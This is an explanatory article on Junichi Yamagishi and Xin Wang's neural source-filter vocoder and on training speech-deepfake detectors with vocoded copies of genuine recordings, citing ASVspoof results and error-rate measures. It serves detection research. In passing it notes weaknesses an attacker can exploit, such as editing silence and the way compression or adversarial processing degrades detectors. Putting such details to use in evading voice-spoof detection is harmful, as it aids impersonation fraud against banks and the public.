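# Junichi Yamagishi's neural vocoder research and its consequences for spoof detection

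## Vocoders, voice spoofing and how detectors are scored

A vocoder is the part of a speech synthesis system that produces the sound. It takes a set of acoustic features, which typically describe the pitch and the energy in each frequency band from moment to moment, and turns them into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Most synthetic voices pass through a vocoder or something like one, so vocoders interest both the people who build these voices and the people who try to detect them.

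Junichi Yamagishi and Xin Wang, of the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, have worked on both vocoders and spoof detection. Yamagishi, a professor with a 2006 doctorate in speech synthesis, co-organised a 2013 conference session on voice spoofing and then the ASVspoof challenges, public competitions in detecting fake speech that began in 2015, according to the institute's profile *Junichi Yamagishi*. Wang, first author of the pair's main papers on vocoders and detection, completed a doctorate under Yamagishi in 2018, according to Wang's CV, and joined the ASVspoof organisers in 2019. Together they designed a fast vocoder, the neural source-filter model, and later used it and other vocoders to generate training data for detectors.

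### From text to waveform

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes text-to-speech as a chain of stages. A linguistic front end converts the text into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. An acoustic model, nowadays a neural network, predicts acoustic features from the phonemes, and a vocoder turns those features into a waveform. Voice conversion takes a recording of one person and produces the same words in someone else's voice. One module extracts the linguistic content of the recording, and another extracts the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, heard as pitch. A conversion model combines the two with a numerical description of the target speaker to produce new acoustic features, which a vocoder then turns into a waveform.

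The database that Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues built for the third challenge, described in *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), includes a text-to-speech attack labelled A01. An off-the-shelf program converts the text into labels for sounds and pitch accents, and a statistical model sets how long each sound lasts. For each frame, a neural network then predicts F0 and 60 numbers that describe the spectrum. A neural vocoder called WaveNet generates the audio from these values.

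Acoustic features do not fully determine the waveform. A spectrogram, for example, gives the energy in each frequency band but omits the phase, which is how the waves in different bands line up in time. Many waveforms fit the same spectrogram, and the vocoder's design and training determine which one it produces, whatever the text, speaker or acoustic model. If the output consistently differs from real recordings in some way, that difference is a vocoder artefact, and every system that uses the same vocoder is likely to produce it.

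This matters for detection because there are far fewer vocoders than spoofing systems. The 2019 database has 19 attack labels. Four of those attacks generate their audio with WORLD, a conventional signal-processing vocoder, and three use WaveNet. A detector that could recognise the traces of these two vocoders would have a way to detect seven of the 19 attacks, including both text-to-speech and voice conversion. The next challenge included more than 100 attack algorithms. Many of them shared vocoders, so *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analysed the results by broad category of vocoder rather than by individual system.

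Two attacks in the 2019 database, A10 and A11, come close to a controlled experiment on the vocoder's effect. Both use the same text-to-speech system, Tacotron 2, up to the final step. A10 then generates the waveform with a neural vocoder, WaveRNN, while A11 uses the Griffin-Lim algorithm, an older method that needs no training. Wang and colleagues ran two baseline detectors on both attacks and reported the equal error rate, where 0% is perfect and 50% is no better than guessing. The first detector's error rate was 15.16% on A10 and 0.08% on A11, a difference of about 190 times. The second detector's was 18.97% on A10 and 0.12% on A11.

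That result shows that the final step, the vocoder, matters a great deal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to detect fakes by this step. But neither WaveRNN nor Griffin-Lim was in the detectors' training data, and one was easy to detect while the other was hard, so training a detector on some vocoders doesn't guarantee that it will recognise others.

Some systems don't use a conventional vocoder. Attack A04 splices together fragments of real recordings. Sun and colleagues note that some recent systems predict the discrete tokens of an audio codec instead of the spectrogram that older ones predicted, or generate the waveform directly. In *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure*, Wang and Yamagishi (2023) assume only that most text-to-speech and voice conversion systems end with a vocoder or "vocoder-like module".

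### What a countermeasure does

Research on detecting fake speech grew out of a weakness in automatic speaker verification, which telephone banks, for example, use to check that a caller is the customer. A verification system compares the caller's voice with recordings the customer made earlier. It is designed to tell people apart, not to detect a good synthetic copy of the customer's voice.

Wang and colleagues measured how well different spoofing attacks fooled a speaker verification system. The system had an equal error rate of 2.48% when the impostors were other people speaking in their own voices. Against the 13 attacks in the evaluation data, the rate ranged from 3.92% to 64.52%, and an attack that used a neural source-filter vocoder reached 40.39%. A rate above 50% means that the fakes tended to score as better matches for the target speakers than the speakers' genuine recordings did.

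A countermeasure is a detector that closes this gap by scoring how likely a recording is to be bona fide (recorded from a human) rather than spoofed. In a bank, it works alongside speaker verification, and a caller has to pass both checks. The two can fail on different attacks. The attack that gave the verification system an error rate of only 3.92% gave one of the baseline countermeasures an error rate of 19.62%.

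A countermeasure can also work alone. If someone posts a fabricated recording of a politician, there is no login to protect, and the only question is whether the speech is real. Human listeners are an unreliable substitute. Sun and colleagues cite a large online experiment in which people spotted about 73% of the fakes. In *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report on 53 teams that entered the fifth challenge. Many of the teams' detectors performed well, but performance fell when attackers added processing designed to mislead a detector, or when a neural codec had compressed the audio.

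Most countermeasures have two parts, a feature extractor and a classifier. The 2019 baselines used features that engineers had specified by hand. One baseline cuts the recording into 20-millisecond windows, measures each window's energy in 20 frequency bands, and condenses the result into a short list of coefficients. Its classifier has two statistical models, one fitted to bona fide speech and one to spoofed speech. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods that the two models assign to the recording.

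Wang and Yamagishi's later detectors replace the hand-made features with a self-supervised front end, a large speech model already trained on unlabelled audio. They chose a model from the wav2vec 2.0 family, which is trained to identify what belongs in masked stretches of a recording. Because this training needs no labels, it can use enormous amounts of audio. The model converts a recording into a sequence of feature vectors. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2022) describes a detector whose classifier averages these vectors over time, passes the average through three fully connected layers, and outputs a single score. Training on labelled bona fide and spoofed speech then adjusts the classifier and the speech model together.

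### The equal error rate

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. Suppose the detector accepts every recording that scores above the threshold and flags the rest as fake. Raising the threshold catches more fakes and also flags more genuine speech, while lowering it does the reverse. At some point the share of fakes that get through equals the share of genuine recordings that the detector wrongly flags. That common value is the equal error rate, or EER. (In the ASVspoof papers a "miss" is a rejected genuine recording and a "false alarm" is an accepted fake. The example that follows uses "false alarm" in the everyday sense, for a genuine call flagged as fake.)

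The best detector in Wang and Yamagishi's 2022 paper reached an EER of 7.55% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake celebrity speech. Imagine a detector with that error rate screening 10,000 telephone calls, of which 100 are fake, with the threshold at the equal-error point:

| | Flagged as fake | Accepted as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake calls | about 92 | about 8 |
| 9,900 genuine calls | about 747 | about 9,153 |

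The detector catches 92 of the 100 fakes but also raises 747 false alarms, so only 11% of the roughly 840 flagged calls are fake. This share is low because genuine calls outnumber fakes by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on genuine calls produces many false alarms. The EER does not reflect how common fakes are, and an operator with these figures would probably choose a different threshold.

The ASVspoof organisers eventually changed their main measure for reasons of this kind. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that the fifth challenge ranked stand-alone detectors by a cost function, which adds the rate of accepted fakes to a weighted rate of rejected genuine speech. The weight is the cost of rejecting a genuine recording divided by the cost of accepting a fake, multiplied by the ratio of genuine to fake recordings. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings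 are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording, so the weight is (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. If 1% are fake, as in the telephone example, the weight rises to 9.9 and rejections of genuine speech dominate the cost.

The main version of the cost shares a weakness with the EER, because both use the threshold that works best once the true labels are known. A bank has to set its threshold beforehand, so the organisers also reported the cost at a threshold fixed in advance. Wang and Yamagishi's papers on training data predate the fifth challenge and use the EER throughout.

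### The test sets, and what happens when they are pooled

An EER belongs to a detector and a test set together. Wang and Yamagishi use eight sets, three of which are versions of others with silence removed:

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Clean studio speech in English, and fakes from 13 attacks, 11 of them absent from the standard training data |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA ("logical access") | The same 13 attacks and the same speakers, mostly after transmission over telephone or internet-call networks |
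| ASVspoof 2021 DF ("deepfake") | Fakes from more than 100 attack algorithms and genuine speech from three source collections, mostly after compression in formats such as mp3 |
| Trimmed versions of these three | The same kinds of material without silence: at both ends of each recording for 2019, throughout for 2021 |
| WaveFake | Ten sets of generated speech from six neural network architectures, in two languages |
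| In-the-Wild | Genuine and fake speech of more than 50 English-speaking celebrities and politicians, collected from the internet |

Frank and Schönherr (2021), in *WaveFake*, assembled the fifth of these because research on deepfakes had concentrated on images and neglected audio.

The trimmed versions exist because genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 material begin and end with long silences, which text-to-speech systems do not reproduce. Liu and colleagues tried a detector that measured only the proportion of silence in each recording, and its EER on this material was 24.98%, far better than chance. An attacker can defeat this cue by editing the silence. Real detectors appear to rely on it too. When Wang and Yamagishi trained their self-supervised detector on the standard 2019 training data, its EER on the 2019 test set was 2.98%, and trimming the ends raised it to 15.56%.

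In-the-Wild is an even harder test, and detectors that perform similarly on familiar data can perform very differently on it. In the same paper, two other detectors trained on the same data did about as well on the 2019 test set as the one with the self-supervised front end. One used hand-made features and had an EER of 3.32%. The other, a network called AASIST that works on the raw waveform, had an EER of 1.54%. On In-the-Wild, the first rose to 72.19% and AASIST to 46.94%, compared with 26.65% for the detector with the self-supervised front end. All three error rates are too high for practical use, and only the self-supervised detector did clearly better than chance.

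Wang and Yamagishi also report a pooled EER, for which they merge all the test sets and apply a single threshold. This is stricter than averaging the separate EERs because it also penalises a detector whose scores shift from one test set to another. Suppose that in one test set genuine speech always scores 5 and fakes always score 3, while in another, equally large, genuine speech scores 2 and fakes score 0. Each set on its own has an EER of 0%, with thresholds of 4 and 1. When the sets are merged, the fakes from the first outscore the genuine speech from the second. A threshold of 2.5 then rejects half of the genuine speech and accepts half of the fakes, so the pooled EER is 50%.

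Wang and Yamagishi's 2023 experiments produced a milder case. They compared a detector built on one speech model with another that used the difference between the outputs of two speech models. The two-model detector had the lower EER on five of the eight test sets, including 1.48% against 7.33% on WaveFake, and was at most about 0.2 percentage points worse on the other three. But its pooled EER was higher, at 12.95% against 11.13%, because its scores on the different sets were poorly aligned. The pooled figure better reflects practical use, since a deployed detector applies one threshold to every call and has no label showing which test set the call resembles. However, pooling gives more weight to large sets such as ASVspoof 2021 DF, which has about 534,000 recordings, compared with about 71,000 in ASVspoof 2019.

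A detector can do poorly on pooled data because of the genuine speech rather than better fakes. The top system in the 2021 deepfake task had an EER of 0.33% when both the genuine and the fake speech came from the ASVspoof 2019 source, and 15.63% on all three sources together. When Liu and colleagues used genuine speech from 2019 alone but fakes from every source, the EER was only 0.55%. The higher pooled error came from genuine recordings in the two added collections, which received lower scores than the genuine speech from 2019. Silence may again be part of the explanation, since the proportion of silence in genuine recordings also differs between the 2019 collection and the added ones.

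## How the neural source-filter model generates speech

In 2018 the best-sounding neural vocoders were very slow. WaveNet, which generated the audio for three of the attacks in the 2019 database, is autoregressive, meaning it computes each audio sample from the samples before it. At 16,000 samples a second, a five-second sentence takes 80,000 steps, and no step can begin until the previous one has finished. Training avoids this wait because the earlier samples come from a real recording, so the network can work on every position at once.

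*Neural source-filter waveform models for statistical parametric speech synthesis* (Wang, Takaki and Yamagishi, 2019) reports that a pilot network produced unintelligible speech when it predicted all the samples together from the acoustic features and learned by minimising the squared difference from the real waveform. The paper attributes this to the training method, which treats neighbouring samples as independent although they are closely related in real speech. The output was too smooth to carry the resonances, or formants, by which listeners tell one vowel from another.

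Other groups had built fast vocoders, but these were hard to train. WaveGlow turns random noise into a waveform in one pass, and in one study of Japanese speech its training took a month on four graphics cards. Parallel WaveNet and ClariNet train a fast "student" network to match a slow "teacher". This requires a fully trained WaveNet as the teacher, and extra training criteria without which the student produces only mumbled speech.

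The neural source-filter (NSF) model starts from a signal that already has the right pitch, which makes the network's task easier. *Neural Source-Filter-Based Waveform Model for Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (Wang, Takaki and Yamagishi, 2018) takes the idea from classical models of speech, in which the vocal folds produce a buzz (the source) and the throat and mouth shape it into speech sounds (the filter). The model has a source module, a filter module, and a condition module that prepares the acoustic features for the other two.

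### The condition and source modules

The model receives one frame of acoustic features for every 5 milliseconds of speech. Each frame contains an F0 value and a description of the spectrum, such as the energy in 80 frequency bands. At 16 kHz, a frame covers 80 samples, so the condition module copies each F0 value 80 times and sends the copies to the source module. It also passes the spectral features through two small neural network layers, appends the F0 value, and upsamples the result to give the filter module one vector of 64 numbers per sample.

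The source module contains almost no machine learning. Where the speech is voiced, meaning that the vocal folds are vibrating, it computes a sine wave with a little noise added:

e(t) = α · sin( 2π · [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(t)] / R + φ ) + n(t)

f(t) is the F0 at sample t, R is the sampling rate, φ is a random starting phase, and α is the amplitude, set to 0.1. The noise n(t) is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 0.003. In unvoiced sounds such as "s", where F0 is recorded as zero, the module outputs only noise, scaled up to (α/3σ) · n(t) to be about as loud as the sine.

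The formula adds up all the F0 values so far, which keeps the wave continuous when the pitch changes. If it multiplied the current F0 by the elapsed time instead, a change from 200 to 200.5 Hz one second into a sentence would make the wave jump by half a cycle.

If F0 stays at 200 Hz, each sample moves the sine forward by 200/16,000, or 1/80, of a cycle, so one period lasts 80 samples. The module then repeats the calculation at multiples of F0, which gives eight sines at 200, 400, 600 and so on up to 1,600 Hz. Wang and colleagues stopped at eight because the highest F0 in their recordings was about 500 Hz. At that F0, the eighth sine is at 4,000 Hz, where each cycle has only four samples.

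Finally, the module merges the eight sines into one signal:

e(t) = tanh( w₁e₁(t) + w₂e₂(t) + … + w₈e₈(t) + b )

In the source module, training adjusts only the eight weights and the constant b. The merged signal has the intonation of the sentence but no vowels or consonants.

### The filter module

The filter module turns this buzz into speech. The baseline version has five blocks in a row, each with ten layers of dilated convolution. Each layer combines values from three points in time, and the spacing between them doubles from layer to layer, from 1 sample to 512. One block can therefore draw on 2,047 samples, or about 128 milliseconds of sound. Each layer also receives the vectors from the condition module, which encode the speech sound to produce.

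Each block computes two signals, a and b, from its convolutions and outputs input × b + a. The sine wave can therefore pass through all five blocks and change a little in each. Wang and colleagues looked at the signals between the blocks of a trained model. The source signal had harmonics but no formants, the formants emerged gradually from block to block, and the pitch stayed the same.

None of these steps uses a previously generated output sample, so the model can compute the whole waveform in parallel.

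### Training on spectra

During training, the model generates speech from the acoustic features of a real recording, and a loss function measures how far the result is from that recording. The NSF loss compares spectra. It cuts both waveforms into short overlapping windows, calculates the power in each frequency band, and computes

L = 1/(2NK) · Σ [ log( (P + η) / (P̂ + η) ) ]²

where P is the power in one band of one window of the real recording, P̂ is the corresponding power in the generated speech, and the sum runs over all N windows and K bands. The constant η, 0.00001, prevents division by zero. Because of the logarithm, the loss depends on ratios. If η is negligible, a band with half the correct power adds (log 0.5)², or about 0.48, to the sum, and so does a band with twice the correct power. Quiet bands therefore count as well as loud ones.

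The model's total loss is the sum of three versions of L, with windows of 5, 20 and 120 milliseconds, because no single window length captures both timing and frequency precisely. The 5-millisecond window shows more precisely when something happens, but it can only separate frequencies that are at least about 200 Hz apart. The 120-millisecond window can separate frequencies about 8 Hz apart, but it blurs timing.

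The loss does not directly penalise phase errors, because power does not depend on phase. Wang and colleagues tried adding a phase term in their 2018 paper. The phase error fell during training, but the speech sounded no better, so they left the term out. An NSF vocoder can therefore closely match a recording's power spectrum and still produce a differently shaped waveform, which may be one source of vocoder artefacts.

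### Which parts matter

To find out which parts of the design were essential, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time, trained each reduced model on five hours of speech, and asked people to rate the results from 1 to 5. The raters were 245 paid native speakers of Japanese, who completed 1,444 rounds of listening.

When the source module supplied only noise, without sine waves, the speech was intelligible but sounded unnatural because its pitch was unstable. The filter could form speech sounds from noise but could not create a steady periodic structure. The overtones mattered much less, as the 2018 paper's analysis of the same test found no significant difference in score between the full model and one with a single sine at F0 and a random starting phase.

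The model also needed all three window lengths. Models trained with only one or two scored lower, and their speech contained a sound like a train of pulses. With the 20-millisecond window alone, the generated samples clustered around one peak in each window. Adding the 5-millisecond window reduced this fault, presumably because the loss then depended on where the energy fell within the longer window.

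The researchers also changed how each block modifies its input. Setting b to zero made each block replace its input, and voiced sounds lost their stable periodic structure. Fixing b at 1 made each block only add to its input, which simplified the model but still raised its ratings.

### Three versions of the model

The simplified NSF model follows from that last result. Its blocks only add to their input and omit much of what the baseline inherited from WaveNet. The simplification cut the number of parameters from 1.83 million to 1.07 million and made generation about 50% faster.

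Both versions still had trouble with unvoiced sounds, and consonants such as "s" sometimes came out badly or as silence. Wang and colleagues found that a trained model's internal signals resembled waveforms during voiced sounds and noise during unvoiced ones. They suspected that one filter could not generate both kinds of sound well.

The harmonic-plus-noise version of the model has two branches. Five blocks turn the sine-based source into the periodic part of the speech, and a single block turns plain noise into the rest. A low-pass filter on the periodic branch and a high-pass filter on the noise branch determine which frequencies each contributes. In voiced sounds, the periodic branch supplies most of the spectrum, up to at least 5 kHz. In unvoiced sounds, it supplies only the lowest part, up to about 1 kHz, and noise dominates from 3 kHz upwards.

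### Speed, quality and pitch control

Wang and colleagues measured speed on one Nvidia P100 graphics card, with all the models in the same software toolkit. The memory-saving mode is for long recordings, which would otherwise exceed the card's memory.

| Vocoder | Parameters | Samples per second | Samples per second, memory-saving mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 2.96 million | 190 | not needed |
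| Baseline NSF | 1.83 million | 227,000 | 20,000 |
| Simplified NSF | 1.07 million | 343,000 | 78,000 |
| Harmonic-plus-noise NSF | 1.20 million | 335,000 | 71,000 |

At these rates, WaveNet takes seven minutes to generate a five-second sentence, while the harmonic-plus-noise model takes about a quarter of a second. Even in memory-saving mode, the harmonic-plus-noise model generates speech more than four times faster than real time. It also trains faster, taking 1.9 hours for one pass through 15 hours of speech, compared with 3.0 hours for WaveNet.

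The gain in speed came with little or no loss of quality. In the 2018 listening test, the baseline model scored about 0.12 points below the best WaveNet on the five-point scale, and above the conventional vocoder WORLD. In the 2019 comparison, the harmonic-plus-noise version was about as good as WaveNet. When the models used acoustic features that another network had predicted from text, as in a real text-to-speech system, this version was slightly better than the strongest models from the earlier test.

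These results come from recordings of one Japanese woman reading aloud, and the researchers built the competing WaveNet themselves. They didn't compare NSF with the other fast vocoders and left tests on several speakers for later.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested control over pitch. A spectrogram also contains pitch information, which can conflict with the F0 contour when a vocoder receives both. The researchers generated three slightly different F0 contours for each test sentence, combined each with the same spectrogram, and measured the pitch of the resulting speech. The correlation between input and output F0 was about 0.99 for the harmonic-plus-noise model and about 0.92 for WaveNet.

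The correlation of 0.92 means little because the three contours for a sentence were so similar. WaveNet's output matched the contours it had not received just as well as the one it had. The output correlated at about 0.97 with the pitch implied by the spectrogram, so WaveNet evidently took its pitch from there and made little use of the F0 input. With an NSF model, a user can change the pitch simply by changing the F0 values.

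### Later changes to the source and the filters

The harmonic-plus-noise model switches between two fixed pairs of filters, one for voiced sounds and one for unvoiced. In real speech, the maximum voice frequency, above which noise takes over from the harmonics, varies from moment to moment. Wang and Yamagishi (2019), in *Neural Harmonic-plus-Noise Waveform Model with Trainable Maximum Voice Frequency*, had the network predict this frequency from the acoustic features. The best of their three variants starts from 5.6 kHz for voiced sounds and 2.4 kHz for unvoiced ones, and the network can shift either value by up to 1.6 kHz. In a test with around 150 listeners, it did as well as WaveNet and the fixed-filter version, and it ran at the same speed as the latter. The other two variants gave the network more freedom and did worse. One set the frequency to its maximum for every sound, which removed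 noise that is necessary for speech to sound natural.

The other change was to the sine waves, which suit clear, regular voices, whereas creaky or breathy speech is less periodic. In *Using Cyclic Noise as the Source Signal*, Wang and Yamagishi (2020) replaced them with a burst of noise that starts at each pitch period and gradually fades. This signal repeats at the pitch rate without imposing the smooth shape of a sine wave. Because the randomness made the pitch less stable, they added a loss term that compares only the harmonics. About 710 listeners rated speech from two men and two women. With a suitable rate of decay, cyclic noise scored higher than the sine source on the male voices and equalled it on the female ones.

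### The model as an attack, and in current systems

A fast vocoder also helps someone produce fake speech in bulk. That was the reasoning behind attack A08 in the ASVspoof 2019 database, a text-to-speech system similar to A01 but with an NSF vocoder instead of WaveNet. A08 raised the speaker verification system's error rate to about 40%.

The two baseline detectors, however, identified A08 easily. Wang and colleagues found equal error rates of 0.04% and 0.37%, although the detectors' training data contained no NSF speech. The rates were higher, from 1.26% to 4.92%, on A12 and A15, two attacks in the same evaluation data that used WaveNet, even though the training data included WaveNet speech. A12 and A15 differ from A08 in more than the vocoder, so this doesn't prove that NSF speech is inherently easier to detect. But it does show that a vocoder can do well in listening tests and still leave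 traces that a simple detector can easily find. Wang and Yamagishi later used NSF vocoders to produce training data for detectors.

Other researchers used a modified NSF model to predict phase in HiNet, a vocoder that predicts amplitude and phase separately, according to *Reverberation Modeling for Source-Filter-based Neural Vocoder* (2020). HiNet produced more natural speech than an NSF vocoder in the tests in *A Neural Vocoder with Hierarchical Generation of Amplitude and Phase Spectra* (2019). However, that NSF vocoder was only about as complex as HiNet's phase predictor, so the tests did not compare complete systems of equal size.

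Of the model's parts, the source module has lasted best. Kokoro-82M, a widely used open text-to-speech model with 54 voices, combines it with a version of HiFi-GAN, a vocoder trained against networks that classify speech as real or generated. *Paradee* (Mahendrakar, 2026) describes how Kokoro's waveform generator receives sine waves at the predicted pitch and its first eight overtones, as in an NSF model. HiFTNet, a standalone vocoder, combines the same ideas.

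Mahendrakar trained a copy of Kokoro with a tenth of the parameters and a single voice, keeping the sine source. The copy had a slight buzz, which disappeared when Mahendrakar combined the amplitudes of its output with the phase of the original's. Replacing only the phase between 2 and 8 kHz also removed the buzz. For this voice, the highest of the nine sines is near 1.9 kHz, so the fault began almost exactly where the source signal ended and the network generated the harmonics without it.

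The evidence for the buzz is one person's informal listening to the small copy, not to Kokoro itself. Still, it is a clear case of a vocoder's design determining where an artefact appears. A filter that steadied the phase in that band removed most of the buzz without retraining, though an automatic naturalness score rose only from 4.39 to 4.41 out of 5.

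## How to make spoofed training data from genuine recordings

The ASVspoof 2019 database took more than ten organisations six months to build, because its attacks needed working text-to-speech and voice conversion systems. Such data also goes out of date. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi argue in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) that nobody can assume a detector trained on five-year-old data will catch the latest fakes, however well it did on the test set at the time. Wang (2025) reports in *Unification of speech deepfake detection and speaker privacy protection* that fine-tuning a detector on as little as eight hours of newer fakes clearly reduced the gap between old and new data. Anyone who runs a detector therefore needs new fake speech from time to time, so it matters how hard that speech is to produce.

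Copy-synthesis takes little work because it uses only the last step of speech synthesis. It extracts the acoustic features of a genuine recording and passes them through a vocoder, which rebuilds the same utterance. Wang and Yamagishi label the result as spoofed and train detectors on it. Most vocoders need no transcript, pronunciation rules or description of the speaker, and the ones for their 2022 paper took less than a week to build.

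In copy-synthesis, the vocoder receives features measured from a human voice, so the words, rhythm and intonation are all human. In a real attack, it receives features that another network has predicted, including that network's errors. The method depends on the vocoder leaving similar artefacts in both cases.

The idea is older than neural vocoders. Wang and Yamagishi credit three studies from 2013 to 2015, whose first authors were Zhizheng Wu, Jon Sanchez and Aleksandr Sizov. These studies used conventional signal-processing vocoders to train detectors to recognise phase distortion. Frank and Schönherr used neural vocoders for WaveFake, but only on recordings of two speakers, and they did not report how a detector trained on it would perform on other test sets.

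### The recipe

Wang and Yamagishi started with the 2,580 bona fide utterances, from 20 speakers, in the standard ASVspoof 2019 training set and left out its 22,800 fakes. They extracted the acoustic features of each utterance and gave them to four vocoders: HiFi-GAN, WaveGlow, their own harmonic-plus-noise NSF model, and a combination of NSF and HiFi-GAN. Each vocoder rebuilt every utterance once, which produced 10,320 vocoded utterances, or roughly ten hours of audio. They then trained the detector with the wav2vec 2.0 front end to distinguish the vocoded utterances from the bona fide ones.

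All four vocoders are fast. The researchers left out autoregressive ones such as WaveNet because they are too slow, and the detector later did worse on attacks that used these slower vocoders.

Wang and Yamagishi still used conventional fakes to decide when to stop training. They checked the detector against the ASVspoof 2019 development set, which contains the output of complete text-to-speech and voice conversion systems.

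### Two rules for choosing the vocoders

The researchers made four versions of the training set from the same 2,580 utterances. Three versions used the four vocoders in the recipe above, while Voc.v1 used ready-made vocoders that differed from those four.

| Training set | What the vocoders learned from | Vocoder sampling rate | EER, trimmed ASVspoof 2019 | EER, In-the-Wild | Pooled EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
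| Standard ASVspoof 2019 | (complete synthesis systems) | – | 15.56% | 26.65% | 14.24% |
| Voc.v1 | LibriTTS | 24 kHz | 23.29% | 41.06% | 36.57% |
| Voc.v2 | LibriTTS | 16 kHz | 16.16% | 36.46% | 39.95% |
| Voc.v3 | The 2,580 utterances | 16 kHz | 14.99% | 22.26% | 19.39% |
| Voc.v4 | LibriTTS, then the 2,580 utterances | 16 kHz | 9.52% | 19.45% | 16.35% |

One of Wang and Yamagishi's rules is to avoid resampling. The ASVspoof recordings are sampled at 16 kHz, so for Voc.v1 they had to convert the recordings to 24 kHz, run the vocoder and convert the output back. A 16 kHz recording contains nothing above 8 kHz, and a vocoder trained on true 24 kHz speech may produce artefacts when that band is empty. A detector can learn to recognise those artefacts, but this doesn't help it detect attacks that involve no resampling.

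The evidence for this rule is modest, though the rule is easy to follow. The detector trained on Voc.v2 had a lower EER than the one trained on Voc.v1 on all eight test sets, but its pooled EER was higher, presumably because its scores were poorly aligned across test sets. The two training sets also used different vocoders, so Wang and Yamagishi repeated the comparison with HiFi-GAN speech alone. The detector trained on the 16 kHz version did better on seven of the eight test sets, with a pooled EER of 36.99% against 42.16%. However, both detectors performed poorly, and the two copies of HiFi-GAN came from different toolkits.

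The other rule, to tune the vocoder to the recordings it will process, has better support. Voc.v2 and Voc.v4 differ only in that the Voc.v4 vocoders had further training on the 2,580 utterances, which cut the pooled EER from 39.95% to 16.35%. An untuned vocoder probably makes cruder errors on unfamiliar voices and microphones, and a detector that learns to spot crude errors will miss a well-made fake. However, Voc.v4 gave higher error rates than Voc.v2 on all four ASVspoof 2021 test sets, where most of the audio has been through compression or a telephone network.

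Even Voc.v4 had a higher pooled EER than the standard training set, although it did better on five of the eight test sets. The standard set did better on the other three, which are the ASVspoof test sets that still have their silences, and Wang and Yamagishi suspect that the silences are the reason. A vocoded copy has the same pauses as its original, so a detector trained on such pairs can't learn to use them as a cue.

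### The contrastive feature loss

A detector normally learns from each recording separately, through a loss that penalises wrong scores. Copy-synthesis also provides pairs, since every vocoded utterance has a genuine original. To make use of the pairs, Wang and Yamagishi added a second term, the contrastive feature loss, which compares the recordings in a mini-batch with one another. (A mini-batch is the small group of recordings that a network processes between two adjustments of its parameters.)

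Each mini-batch contains one bona fide utterance and its four vocoded versions. A program called RawBoost, which adds noise and distortion, makes an altered copy of each. That gives two bona fide items and eight vocoded ones. The front end converts each item into a sequence of N feature vectors, and the similarity of two items x and y is

f(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ cos(xₙ, yₙ) / 0.07

where cos(xₙ, yₙ) is the cosine of the angle between the nth vector of x and the nth vector of y. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

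Call the bona fide utterance r, its altered copy r′, and the vocoded items v₁ to v₈. The loss for r is

−log [ exp f(r, r′) / ( exp f(r, r′) + exp f(r, v₁) + … + exp f(r, v₈) ) ]

Suppose r has an average cosine of 0.9 with each of the other nine items. The fraction is then 1/9 and the loss is 2.20. If training reduces r's average cosine with the vocoded items to 0.7 and leaves its average cosine with r′ at 0.9, each vocoded term shrinks to about 6% of the bona fide term, and the loss falls to 0.38. The calculation for a vocoded item is similar but averages over the seven other vocoded items. Training therefore pulls items of the same class together and pushes the two classes apart.

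The comparison goes vector by vector, so it works best if the items are aligned in time. A vocoded copy has almost exactly the same timing as its original, so the nth vectors of all ten items describe the same moment of the same word in the same voice. RawBoost alters both genuine and vocoded items, so the only consistent difference between them is the vocoder's effect. In the standard training set, the fakes have no matching originals, so a comparison would mix the traces of synthesis with differences in wording and timing.

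The next table compares the standard training set with Voc.v4. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training set | RawBoost | Contrastive loss | Pooled | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 2021 LA | The same, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | no | 14.24% | 26.65% | 7.53% | 28.80% |
| Standard | yes | no | 13.12% | 16.17% | 3.63% | 21.18% |
| Standard | yes | yes, unpaired | 13.68% | 17.07% | 3.30% | 26.98% |
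| Voc.v4 | no | no | 16.35% | 19.45% | 24.39% | 21.43% |
| Voc.v4 | yes | no | 13.13% | 12.08% | 16.55% | 19.37% |
| Voc.v4 | yes | yes, unpaired | 13.15% | 9.37% | 16.67% | 15.05% |
| Voc.v4 | yes | yes, paired | 11.27% | 7.55% | 17.90% | 14.57% |

Augmentation and the paired loss together reduced the pooled EER from 16.35% to 11.27%, and the EER on In-the-Wild from 19.45% to 7.55%. Augmentation accounts for more than half of each reduction. With unpaired mini-batches, the contrastive loss lowered the EER on In-the-Wild but did not change the pooled EER, which fell to 11.27% only with pairing.

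Training on the standard set with the same augmentation gave a pooled EER of 13.12%, less than two percentage points worse than training on vocoded data. The gap was much larger on In-the-Wild, where vocoded data gave 7.55% and the standard set 16.17%. But the standard set did far better on ASVspoof 2021 LA, the telephone and internet-call test, with 3.63% against 17.90% for vocoded data.

Silence again seems to be part of the reason, because the order reverses on the trimmed version of that test. Transmission also contributes. When Wang and Yamagishi added copies compressed as mp4 or ogg files to the vocoded training data, alongside RawBoost, the EER on ASVspoof 2021 LA fell from 17.90% to 10.73% and the pooled EER fell to 9.51%. The EER on In-the-Wild rose slightly, to 9.22%.

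### Scaling up to 9,000 hours

Ten hours is very little for a method whose main advantage is that it produces data easily. In their 2023 paper, Wang and Yamagishi applied the same four vocoders to VoxCeleb2, which contains 2,360 hours of speech from 5,994 people. They first tuned the vocoders on VoxCeleb2, as their own rule requires, and ended up with 9,440 hours of vocoded speech. Vocoder speed matters at this scale. At the rates that Wang and colleagues measured in 2019, one graphics card would need about five days to process 2,360 hours of speech with the harmonic-plus-noise NSF model and about 23 years with WaveNet.

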